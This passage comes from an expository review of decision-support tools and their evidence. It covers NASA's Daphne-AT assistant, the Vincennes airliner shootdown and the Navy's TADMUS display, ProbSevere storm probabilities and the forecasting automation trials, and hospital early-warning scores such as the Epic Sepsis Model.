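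The chart is a plausible explanation, although no experiment has separated its effect from that of experience. The chart contained much the same links between readings, faults and procedures as Daphne-AT, and for a familiar fault, looking at a page may be as fast as using a computer. A lack of trust is a less likely reason, because crew members who worked alone in HERA gave the assistant only slightly lower trust scores than the laboratory group did, and the difference could be due to chance.

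Controllers might well have made better decisions with Vista than with the old crowded screen, but a well-designed fixed screen might have helped them just as much. To find out whether the probabilities or the changing displays were worth having, NASA would have needed to test Vista against the best simple display it could make.

Selva reasonably suspects that an assistant is most useful for complex or unfamiliar faults, but these experiments give little support for this because the version of Daphne-AT they tested relied on patterns of known faults. They also could not show much about over-reliance, because the assistant was almost always right. Selva said that in later studies that varied the assistant's accuracy, trust rose and fell with it. Everyone in HERA also knew that the air supply was safe, so nobody made these decisions in real danger.

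Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, report that the team gave up on letting the HERA crews talk to Daphne-AT because speech recognition got much worse inside the habitat, probably due to echoes. Crew members still needed to be able to use the assistant while their hands were busy with equipment.

The crew also could not enter their own observations into Daphne-AT. A clogged filter and a broken sensor may produce the same telemetry, and rearranging the screen cannot distinguish them. Dutta and colleagues planned a version that would prompt a crew member to look at the filter and use the answer to update its diagnosis.

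EVRI does not apply to such a request, because the computer does not yet have the crew member's findings. For these cases, Horvitz and Barry point to an older measure, the expected value of information, which averages over the possible findings. In the burn example, continuing has an expected value of 80 when the chance of a real fault is 20%. If an inspection could show for certain whether the fault was real, the operator would stop in the 20% of cases with a real fault, for a value of 70, and continue in the rest, for a value of 100. The average is 94, so the inspection is worthwhile if the delay reduces that value by less than 14.

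*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a later prototype in which software identifies what evidence is missing about a fault, and a crew member or robot gathers it, if necessary from a space that may be hazardous. The software then revises its diagnosis, and the crew must authorize any response. The prototype shows that the parts work together, but its designers have not yet tested whether it improves diagnoses or crew performance. They suggest testing it in a mock Mars habitat, where they could measure diagnostic accuracy, workload, trust and the quality of the crew's decisions.

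## Naval air defence: showing the evidence for and against an identification

Vista diagnosed engines that its designers knew thoroughly, whereas a warship's crew must identify aircraft it often cannot see and judge what their pilots intend. A hostile pilot may also be trying to mislead the crew. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy then developed a display that showed officers the evidence about an aircraft without assigning a probability to each explanation.

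### Seven minutes

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with Iran's air force, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its course led toward the ship, and it did not answer repeated radio warnings. Captain Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft. He had known about it for three minutes and 40 seconds, during which one of the ship's guns jammed and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor.

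The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares what the crew reported with what the ship's computers recorded.

| Evidence | Crew's reports | Ship's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending, 7,800 feet | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
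| Transponder | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of a type that any aircraft can send |
| Route | Off the line that airliners usually followed | 3.4 miles off center, in a corridor 20 miles wide |

The four large screens in front of Captain Rogers and his senior officers could not display height. Operators had to read it as a number on a smaller screen at their own consoles. The number rose steadily, but one operator kept announcing that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air defense passed this on without checking the number in front of him. He later explained that he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues. Rogers was watching the gunboats and left such readings to others.

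The F-14 label probably came from a badly aimed receiver. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radar signal with a code. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, but his equipment stayed aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty thought it could have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator then labelled the contact as an F-14 on the large screen. One officer called out that it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

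Fogarty concluded that the ship's radar and weapons system, Aegis, had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Drawing on advice from Navy medical specialists, he suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of an explanation unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. He also allowed that the operator or his listeners might simply have confused the aircraft's distance with its height. The reported descent of 1,000 feet per mile fits this explanation well, because a listener who mistook distances of "eleven, ten, nine" miles for heights in thousands of feet would think the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet every mile.

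The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Both found Rogers's decision reasonable, though the US military was judging its own officer. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, saw an altitude reading of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft harmless, but it was not heading for his ship.

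Fogarty recommended making it possible to show an aircraft's altitude on the large screens. Crowe also wanted the screens to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

### A history instead of a number

The Navy responded with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes it as a joint project of a Navy systems laboratory in San Diego and a training center in Orlando. Its researchers first watched experienced officers work through simulated missions with their existing equipment. The officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and sometimes kept their first assessment of an aircraft regardless of what they learned later.

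*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype display built to prevent such errors. It was meant for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who together assess threats and choose a response. One of its two screens is mainly a map, and the other gives details of the selected aircraft or ship.

The most prominent detail is the track profile, a graph of the aircraft's height against its distance from the ship. Each time an officer selects the aircraft, the graph replays its whole path. It also marks where the aircraft could hit the ship and where the ship could hit the aircraft. Flight 655 would have appeared as a line climbing steadily as it came closer. An arrow in a summary panel beside the graph shows whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending, so nobody has to remember the last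 reading and compare it with the new one.

Below the profile, the response manager shows planned actions, such as sending a warning, on a timeline. It marks the best period for each action and shows which ones the crew has already taken. A row of buttons along the bottom of the screens lists the most urgent contacts in order. The buttons change places as priorities change, which is meant to draw the attention of an officer absorbed in a single contact, as Rogers was.

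The "basis for assessment" panel lists the evidence for and against the program's current classification of a contact as a threat, a non-threat or unknown. It also lists missing information and the assumptions an officer must make to accept that classification. For Flight 655, the evidence for a threat would have included its course toward the ship and the unanswered warnings. Its climb and its position inside the air corridor would have counted against a threat. One assumption would have been that the aircraft carried a weapon able to hit a ship. Morrison and colleagues suggest that an officer could test such an assumption by sending a friendly aircraft to look, although the Vincennes had none close enough.

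### Recognition or probabilities?

The TADMUS designers started from a study of how naval officers decide, rather than giving each explanation a probability bar as Vista's designers would have. In 87% of the information exchanges used to assess a situation, officers matched what they saw to something familiar. In 12% they built a story to explain events that fitted no familiar pattern. They chose 94% of their actions by recognizing which standard tactic applied.

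These figures agreed with the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of naturalistic decision making, which holds that experienced people under pressure mostly recognize a situation and act without comparing options. The designers therefore gave officers the profile to help them recognize patterns and the evidence list to help them build stories. They decided not to filter the data heavily or automate the decision. *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) explains that the display was to support "those processes which decision makers already use". *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) adds that the designers also aimed to compensate for the limits of human memory and attention.

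The study of officers' habits gives limited support for this choice, because the officers' equipment showed no probabilities and the study could not test whether they would have used them well. Recognition can also fail, as it did on the Vincennes. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the center of their corridors, so he counted this aircraft's position away from the center as evidence that it was not an airliner.

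Probabilities show how much each piece of evidence should matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten aircraft approaching as Flight 655 did is an attacker. The crew receives a military code from 60% of attackers and, by mistake, from 5% of airliners. On this approach, 90% of attackers descend, as do 5% of airliners. Once the crew has received the code, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

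| What the crew knows about height | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| The aircraft is descending | 96% |
| It is climbing | 12% |
| It is climbing, but half of all attackers would climb too | 41% |

The last row corresponds to Crowe's argument that a climbing aircraft could still be dangerous. He and Crist disagreed partly about how often attackers climb, which a list of evidence for and against does not show. The list gives the climb and the unanswered warnings one line each, even though an airline pilot busy with takeoff may well not be listening to the emergency frequency.

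A good defense of the TADMUS approach is that nobody had reliable figures to put into such a calculation. Unlike plant engineers, who can count pump failures, the Navy had few attacks to count, and an enemy who learned which signs the program used could change tactics. A precise figure of 12% based on guesses might have misled a captain more than a plain list of the evidence. Even with a correct probability, Rogers would still have had to decide how much danger to his crew justified firing on what might be an airliner.

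### Eight teams in a simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display on eight teams of experienced officers. Each team went through four simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many contacts, little time and much ambiguity. In two missions the team had only its usual displays, and in the other two it also had the prototype. The researchers varied the order, and every team trained on both setups beforehand.

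At set moments the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams named significantly more of the critical contacts with the prototype early and midway through a mission. Late in the mission they did about equally well with or without it, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when they had the prototype, but they issued about the same number of warnings either way.

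The officers spent less time passing basic sensor data to each other and had less need to ask about an aircraft's speed, height or transponder code. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype in 66% of checks. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. Morrison and colleagues infer from their other results that the prototype reduced workload, but they do not report a direct measure such as the NASA Task Load Index.

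This is better evidence than any available for Vista, because the same experts handled comparable missions with and without the display. However, Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft, the error that prompted the program. Officers thought the evidence list would help prevent such mistakes, but that is an opinion. A rise in defensive action could come from a greater readiness to act or from a better understanding of the situation.

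The experiment also could not separate the effects of the display's parts. The officers mostly used the panels they could take in at a glance, and found the evidence list most helpful when data conflicted and they had time to read it. Rogers had conflicting data but very little time, so the climbing line might have helped him more than the list.

A display that imitates how experts think is not necessarily useful. One panel used colored squares to show how well an aircraft's readings matched those of known threats. It was the most literal attempt to support recognition, but officers did not like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it.

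### Numbers, faded symbols and circles

The TADMUS display showed the evidence for and against an identification but not how uncertain the identification was. Multi-level alarms show uncertainty using a few categories, and a radar screen can show it with numbers, words or the appearance of the symbols.

Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested symbols that became more degraded or blended as a contact's identity became less certain. They first checked that people could put such symbols in the right order. Participants then identified contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly. One display showed degraded symbols alone, another showed ordinary symbols with a numerical probability, and the third showed degraded symbols with the number.

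Participants with only degraded symbols did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest, so adding a numerical probability to a degraded symbol brought no benefit in this task. A crew that has to compare a probability such as 12% with a threshold for firing would still need the number, because nobody can read an exact percentage from a degraded symbol.

Showing uncertainty can also change which mistakes people tend to make. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), Riveiro and colleagues gave 22 experienced air traffic operators a few minutes to identify and prioritize contacts in an air defense exercise. For one group, line thickness showed how accurate each sensor value was, translucent circles showed where the aircraft might be, and a number from 0 to 1 rated the quality of the track. The other group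 saw the same data without these additions.

The group that saw the uncertainty needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. Its members took no longer and reported no higher workload, but they were not significantly more accurate or confident. They also labeled more contacts hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority. Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts who see uncertainty assume the worst when safety is at stake.

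This result is troubling for anyone who hoped such displays would prevent another Vincennes. An officer who sees how poor the data are may hold fire or decide that waiting is too risky, and these operators tended to be suspicious. The number of false identifications did not differ significantly between the groups, but a sample of 22 people could have been too small to detect a moderate increase.

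*Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) also found no gain in accuracy. Participants chose helicopter landing sites in mountains from maps with and without marked uncertainty. Neither marking the uncertainty nor time pressure affected their accuracy. The task involved no enemy, so the result is more relevant to reading uncertain maps quickly than to deciding whether to fire.

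The best evidence that format can matter comes from a study of submarine officers. A submarine crew listening for another vessel can tell the direction of the sound but not the distance to its source. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) asked 15 officers to maneuver a simulated submarine and say when they knew the target's position well enough to fire a torpedo. Each officer did this once with a table of possible solutions and once with the possibilities drawn on maps and graphs.

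| Result | Maps and graphs | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Shots that would have hit | 80% | 62% |
| Average time to fire | 582 s | 695 s |
| Share of remarks showing mental effort | 27% | 31% |

The difference in time was not significant. The researchers measured effort by recording what officers said while working and counting the conclusions they could not have read directly from the screen. Experts, who taught tactics at the Navy's submarine school, hit about 84% of the time with either display. Instructors in other subjects hit 75% of the time with the maps. Their overall rate was 54%, which suggests they hit only about a third of the time with the table. The maps seem to have helped them with some of the reasoning that experts could do in their heads.

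Kirschenbaum and colleagues report the 18-point gap in hits as statistically significant, but their shot counts are inconsistent. Fifteen officers firing twice each would make 30 shots, yet the paper counts 37 hits and misses. With either total, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The maps also showed a fuller range of possible positions than the table, so the officers may have benefited from the extra information as well as from the format.

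Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar results. In one, officers located a submarine more accurately when an ellipse showed where it might be than when words described the uncertainty. In another, people predicted when a ship would reach a pier, and under the hardest conditions they did best when a faster, larger animation signaled more uncertainty. Kirschenbaum and colleagues propose showing uncertainty about place as an area and uncertainty about time as movement or change. Their own test had only one target, and they warn that in crowded straits and gulfs the areas for several vessels could overlap and clutter the screen.

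## Storm warnings: probabilities for forecasters with minutes to decide

The US Navy had few past attacks from which to estimate the chance of another, but weather forecasters see thousands of thunderstorms a year and often find out within an hour whether one turned dangerous. Since 2016, many forecasters in the United States have used ProbSevere, a program that shows the probability that each storm will produce severe weather in the next hour.

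### Which storms to warn about

The National Weather Service (NWS) issues storm warnings through local offices, each responsible for a group of counties. Forecasters there follow storms on radar, satellite images and lightning maps, and decide which ones need a warning. A storm counts as severe if it produces hail at least an inch across, gusts of at least 58 miles per hour or a tornado. A late warning leaves people less time to take shelter, but warning about every storm would produce many false alarms.

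Forecasters seldom have too many warnings to handle. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of the peak number of tornado warnings an office has in effect at once, which was four or fewer in about 93% of cases. But forecasters also have to watch every other storm that might become dangerous, and storms can strengthen, split or merge within minutes.

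### From radar to a colored outline

ProbSevere comes from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the NWS, and the Cooperative Institute for Meteorological Satellite Studies (CIMSS) at the University of Wisconsin. The program finds and tracks each storm in radar and satellite images. CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* lists four data sources: a national radar network, weather satellites, a lightning sensor network and a short-range computer forecast. Radar provides an estimate of hail size and measures rotation inside the storm. The satellites show how fast the cloud is growing, and the computer forecast describes the surrounding air, including how the wind changes with height.

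The program uses these readings to calculate separate probabilities for hail, wind and tornadoes, and a fourth for any of the three. It updates all four every two minutes, according to a file description from CIMSS (2025).

Version 2 of ProbSevere combined the readings with a simple form of Bayes' rule that treated each one as independent evidence. As an invented example, suppose 10% of storms are severe and a certain radar reading is three times as common in severe storms as in others. That reading raises the probability to 25%. If a second reading repeats the first, the probability should stay at 25%, but a program that treats the two as independent will raise it to 50%.

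Version 3, the current one, uses decision trees instead. Each tree sorts storms through a series of questions about their readings, and the program adds up the results of many trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. This method handles overlapping readings better. The program's developers, Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff (2022), concede in their presentation *ProbSevere* that it is also more of a "black box".

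The forecaster sees the result as two outlines around each storm on the radar picture. The inner outline's color shows the probability of any severe weather, and the outer outline's color shows the probability of a tornado. Hovering over the storm brings up the exact probabilities and some of the readings they are based on. A double click opens a graph of how the probabilities have changed, normally over the past two hours.

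CIMSS's *The impact of satellite inputs in ProbSevere v3* follows one storm in Illinois on a March afternoon. At 1:18 p.m., ProbSevere gave the storm a 30% chance of becoming severe. A jump in lightning soon raised that to about 40%, and at 2 p.m. someone reported wind damage. The tornado probability began to climb at about 2:10 and was 56% when the first tornado report came in at 2:30.

When the developers reran the 1:18 calculation with the satellite's measure of cloud growth set to zero, the probability fell from 30% to 14%. The drop shows how much the program relied on the satellite for this storm. It would take a test on many storms to show whether the satellite data make the program's forecasts more accurate.

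### How good are the probabilities?

Cintineo and colleagues trained version 3 on storms from 2018 to 2020 and tested it on storms from 2021. They scored it with the critical success index, which is

hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

At its best cutoff, version 3 scored between 0.26 and 0.28, compared with 0.24 to 0.26 for version 2. A program that caught 50 of 100 severe storms and gave 85 false alarms would score 0.27. Version 3 is slightly better than version 2, but a forecaster who issued a warning whenever its probability passed the best cutoff would still make many mistakes.

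Calibration improved more clearly. Version 2's probabilities had tended to be too high, and version 3 reduced this bias. As a result, the best range for issuing a warning fell from 60–80% to 40–60%. A forecaster who had learned to wait for 70% would now warn too late, so forecasters had to relearn what the figures meant, as participants did with an overconfident AI in Li and Steyvers's experiment.

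A best cutoff of 40% or more suggests that the stated probabilities were still too high. Warning about one more storm with probability p raises the critical success index only if p ÷ (1 − p) is greater than the current score, so with perfect calibration and a best score of 0.27, the best cutoff would be about 21%. This comparison may not hold if the developers scored the storms in a way that doesn't treat each forecast separately.

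Tornadoes are harder to predict. Version 3's tornado probabilities were much better calibrated than version 2's, but the two versions' best scores were about the same. Version 3's most useful cutoff was 30–40%, and it very rarely gave a tornado probability of 60% or more. A forecaster who waited for a probability above 50% before issuing a warning would miss many tornadoes.

The version tested in 2022 took its data on the surrounding air from an hourly analysis, which the developers later replaced with a high-resolution computer forecast. *ProbSevere version 3* (2024), a journal article based on data up to 2023, reports that version 3 performed better than version 2 in most of the country and in every season. The improvement was again modest for tornadoes.

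The program often gives low probabilities to shallow storms and storms with little lightning, even when they are dangerous. In a squall line, where storms form a continuous band, it may confuse one storm with another. It also uses coarser radar data than forecasters can see.

### What forecasters said after trying it

NOAA tests new tools at its Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, where visiting forecasters issue practice warnings for real storms as they happen. *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed 2022* (Thiel, 2022) describes three weeks of online trials with 19 participants, nearly all of them working forecasters. *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed 2023* (Thiel, 2023) covers another three weeks, one of them in person, with 22 forecasters. In both years, participants tried version 3 with several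 other new products and answered a survey at the end of each day.

| Result | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More confidence in issuing warnings | 51 of 54 answers | 53 of 53 |
| Earlier warnings | 39 of 43 | 36 of 42 |
| More confidence in tornado warnings | 16 of 22 | 9 of 10 |
| Earlier tornado warnings | 11 of 18 | 5 of 6 |
| Practice warnings influenced by ProbSevere | 75 of 82 | 72 of 96 |

The first two rows refer to warnings in general in 2022 and to severe thunderstorm warnings in 2023. All the rows except the last report opinions, and the same people answered on several days. No group of forecasters worked on the same storms without ProbSevere, and Thiel does not compare the practice warnings with what the storms did. These trials did not measure whether the forecasters issued warnings earlier, though they may well have.

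The forecasters' greater confidence is also hard to interpret, because ProbSevere uses much of the same radar data they were already looking at. A forecaster who sees a strong storm on radar and then a high probability from the program may mistakenly count the same evidence twice, as version 2 did with its own readings.

In the trials, forecasters compared ProbSevere's probabilities to decide which of many storms to look at first, and they paid more attention to trends than to any particular value. In 2022, 28 of the 75 warnings that cited ProbSevere mentioned a trend, while only five mentioned a probability passing a certain level. No forecaster in the 2023 trial issued a warning based on the probabilities alone, and some called the probabilities a "nudger".

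In one case, the program drew a forecaster's attention to something they might have missed. It gave a storm in Indiana a 50–60% chance of severe winds, although the radar showed gusts well below the limit for severe wind. The forecaster realized that the storm was moving across the radar beam. Radar measures only motion toward or away from the radar, so the true wind could have been stronger. In Nevada, forecasters overruled a rising tornado probability, which peaked at about 17%, because the cloud base was too high for a tornado to be likely.

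The program also made mistakes that forecasters had to notice. Another Indiana storm showed a persistent sign of a tornado on radar, but its tornado probability rose by only about five points, and the rise coincided with the hourly update of background data. When two storms came close together, the program sometimes merged them and then separated them again, which made the probability jump. A forecaster who looked only at the graph could have mistaken the jump for a change in the storm.

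The hover text took up so much room that forecasters using four panels sometimes had to scroll to read it. When a satellite's lightning data was unavailable for part of the 2023 trial, forecasters noticed little or no change in the program's probabilities.

### A test with a control group

*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did measure whether probabilities improved people's forecasts. The study tested a different program, which turns 18 computer simulations of the next few hours into a probability of hail, wind or a tornado for each predicted storm. Each day for five weeks in spring 2022, one group saw the simulations without the probabilities and another saw both. Each group had two NWS forecasters and four to six other participants, mostly researchers and other weather professionals. Both groups drew maps of the risk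 for two one-hour periods that afternoon.

The group with the probabilities made more accurate maps for all three hazards. Participants who rated the maps the next day, without relying on the scores, also preferred that group's maps. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence, and the group with the probabilities reported looking at more products. In the ProbSevere trials, by contrast, forecasters' confidence rose, but nobody measured their accuracy.

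The experiment was fairly good because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and used live weather. Its main weakness is that both groups used the same website, and only an honor system kept the control group from looking at the probabilities. If anyone in that group looked, the true benefit would be larger than the measured one. The participants also had an hour to draw their first set of maps and another hour to revise them, so the result may not hold for a forecaster with two minutes to decide on a warning.

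### Forecasts that people and software make together

ProbSevere leaves the warning entirely to the forecaster. NOAA's researchers have also tested a system in which software drafts the forecast, which they call Probabilistic Hazard Information, or PHI. Unlike an ordinary warning, which is a fixed shape on a map, a PHI forecast is an outline that moves with the storm. It includes a graph of how likely severe weather is over the coming minutes and shows the storm's expected path.

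In the first of the Testbed trials that Karstens and colleagues describe, held in 2014, six forecasters produced PHI forecasts mostly by hand, taking between 30 seconds and two minutes for each. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* compares their forecasts for two hailstorms with conventional warnings and finds the forecasts more skillful, and reliable at low probabilities. The software's unaided forecasts were potentially better calibrated than the forecasters' and covered less ground unnecessarily, but did worse on the traditional scores for warnings. Two hailstorms are too few to settle whether the forecasters or the software did better.

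From 2015, the software offered a first draft based on ProbSevere. In *Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance in the 2015 Hazardous Weather Testbed*, Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues (2016) explain that forecasters could accept the draft, reject it or change parts of it, such as the probability or the storm's speed. A slider let them hide storms with very low or very high probabilities. The researchers eventually described four levels of automation.

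| Level | Who outlines the storm and follows it | Who sets the probability, speed, direction and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2 | Forecaster | Software, with any changes the forecaster makes |
| 3 | Software | Software, with any changes the forecaster makes |
| 4 | Software | Software |

Forecasters wanted different levels of automation for different storms. They left weak storms to the software and took full control of the most dangerous ones. Tornado forecasts stayed almost entirely manual because in 2015 the software marked so many patches of rotation as possible tornadoes that forecasters deleted the marks and started again.

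### More automation, but not always less work

In 2015, forecasters made about 60% of their forecasts by hand, although automation was available. In 2016 they let the software outline and follow the storm in more than 80% of forecasts, and this remained the most common choice in 2017. Forecasts took about a minute longer to make in 2016 than in the other years, which suggests that automation did not simply save effort.

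Karstens and colleagues blame the design of the tools. Forecasters could adjust an automated outline on the screen, but the software discarded the change when they issued the forecast. They also had to choose a probability at which a warning would begin and rate their confidence separately. The researchers removed or simplified these steps for 2017, and forecasting with automated outlines became faster. This explanation is plausible, but so much changed between the two years that the trial can't show which change mattered most.

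Automation also created work when it failed. If two storms merged, the software might lose track of one, and in 2015 forecasters responded by taking over the outline and moving it themselves. A later version kept the lost storm on the screen and offered to attach its details to the new outline. That worked well on quiet days, but when storms kept splitting and merging, the repairs became a burden at the time forecasters were busiest.

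These findings are based on logs of what forecasters did and how long it took. The forecasters also completed the NASA Task Load Index after each session, but Karstens and colleagues do not compare workload scores or forecast accuracy between levels of automation.

### When forecasters changed the probabilities

Forecasters who let the software track the storm still usually replaced its probabilities, and in 2016 they kept the suggested probability in only about 5% of cases. Harrison, Karstens and McGovern (2017), in *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance*, write that forecasters in the trials up to 2016 had trouble understanding what the automated guidance was based on. They adjusted it often, and sometimes made it worse.

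This is a warning about systems that let operators edit a probability, but the evidence is thin. Harrison and colleagues call the finding preliminary and give no figures for how often a change did harm. Even if forecasters improved the guidance on average, some of their changes would inevitably do harm. In their 2025 talk, *Improving the watch-to-warning space*, Loken and Calhoun say that forecasters' changes added value to the automation in later experiments.

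Forecasters also had a good reason to change the 2016 probabilities. ProbSevere gave one probability for the next hour, but a PHI forecast needed a graph of how the risk would develop. The software therefore assumed that the probability would decline in a straight line, which describes a growing storm poorly. For 2017 the researchers added a program trained to predict the trend, and forecasters kept about 30% of the suggested probabilities. Better guidance may have increased acceptance more than better understanding did, although the tools also changed that year.

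Harrison and colleagues wanted to show forecasters how accurate the software had been in the past. Karstens and colleagues also suggest showing how it produces its results. Flora and colleagues tried something similar, with a chart comparing a storm's main features with those of past severe storms. Participants said the chart helped them understand the software but gave them more to look at, so it may be more useful in training than during an outbreak.

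### From a probability to a warning

The people who receive warnings did not always want probabilities. In 2015, the researchers gave emergency managers, who decide when to sound sirens or move crews, only the PHI forecasts and no warnings. The managers' official plans depended on whether a warning was in effect, so they tried to work out which probabilities should count as a warning. The researchers brought warnings back the next year.

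Forecasters in 2016 had to choose the probability at which a warning would start, and their choices varied widely. If a storm was expected to strengthen, a threshold as high as 80% could limit the warning to a small area farther along the storm's path and make it take effect 25 minutes later. In 2017 the warning covered the whole area of the forecast, but forecasters still disagreed about which storms deserved a warning. Some issued warnings for about half of their forecasts and others for as many as 95%, with a milder advisory for the rest.

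At the end of the 2017 trial, six emergency managers rated the parts of a forecast. All of them gave the forecaster's written discussion ten out of ten. The storm's arrival time came second and the forecaster's confidence third, ahead of the probability, although that confidence was based on the same probabilities. With only six people, this is just a hint that a probability that helps a forecaster choose a storm may be less useful to someone deciding when to close a road.

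### Why storms suit probabilities

Severe storms are common enough for developers to check the probabilities against what happened. In the regions that Flora and colleagues studied, people reported damaging wind 815 times during the two-hour forecast periods of a five-week spring season. A detector on a cooling pump might take years to produce 100 alarms. Tornadoes are much rarer than damaging wind, with 70 reports in the same periods, which may be one reason tornado probabilities have improved less.

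Forecasters also get feedback quickly. ProbSevere's forecast covers only the next hour, so they can often compare it with damage reports during the same shift. The feedback is incomplete because hail that falls on empty land may go unreported and make a correct forecast look like a false alarm.

Finally, forecasters are trained to reason about uncertain weather and can check the probability against other evidence. They can also correct a mistake more easily than most operators, by cancelling a warning or issuing one a few minutes later. These advantages make probabilities easier to learn and use, but a missed tornado can still kill people before the next update.

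### What forecasters use now

Before adopting ProbSevere, the NWS tried it at 52 forecast offices between April and October 2016 (Gravelle, Craven and Radell, 2017, *Evaluating the ProbSevere Model*). Version 2 entered official operations in October 2020, according to *The Development of ProbSevere v3*, a summary from ACT-IAC, a group that connects government and the technology industry. Version 3 has been in operation at NOAA since August 2025 (CIMSS, *ProbSevere v3*).

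PHI has moved more slowly. By early 2025 a fully automated version was running online, but Loken and Calhoun stress that it does not replace the warning. They also describe a newer system that combines ProbSevere with computer simulations to estimate the risk over the next one or two hours, updated every five minutes. They suggest that forecasters recheck any area without a warning where the system gives a 30% chance of severe weather.

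## Hospital early-warning scores: alerts and what happens to patients

Many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk of a sudden decline or of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Because hospitals record which patients die, they can come closer than weather forecasters to learning whether earlier warnings save lives. Researchers have compared death rates with and without several of these programs.

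### From a patient's chart to a score

The older kind of early-warning score needs no computer: a nurse gives each vital sign, such as pulse or breathing rate, points according to how abnormal it is, and calls a rapid-response team if the total passes a threshold. Hospitals across England use NEWS2, a score of this kind. It leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that it produces many false positives.

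Newer programs also use diagnoses, laboratory results and nurses' notes from the electronic record. Some use logistic regression, in which each finding multiplies the odds that the patient will deteriorate. In an invented example, a patient has a 1% chance of collapsing in the next 12 hours, or odds of 1 to 99. Fast breathing triples the odds and an abnormal blood test triples them again, to 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. Developers fit all the multipliers together on the records of past patients, which largely avoids the double counting that affected version 2 of ProbSevere.

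Some programs recalculate the risk every hour and others every 15 minutes. Hospitals also differ in who sees the result.

| Program | What it predicts | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | Sepsis | Hospital staff, as an alert when the score passes a threshold |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours | Nurses working remotely, who contact the hospital |
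| TREWS | Sepsis | Hospital staff, as an alert they can confirm |
| CONCERN | Serious decline within 24 hours | The patient's whole care team, as a green, yellow or red icon |

An alert may also come with instructions. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a program at Stanford Hospital that scores patients from 0 to 100 using 31 measurements. When a patient's score reaches 65, the nurse and physician receive an alert with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. If fewer patients died after a hospital introduced such a program, the cause could be the score, the alert, the meeting or the checklist.

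### An alert for what doctors already suspected

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. An AUC of 0.63 means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% for random guessing.

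Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and most of the patients in that group had already received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one in every 38 patients flagged.

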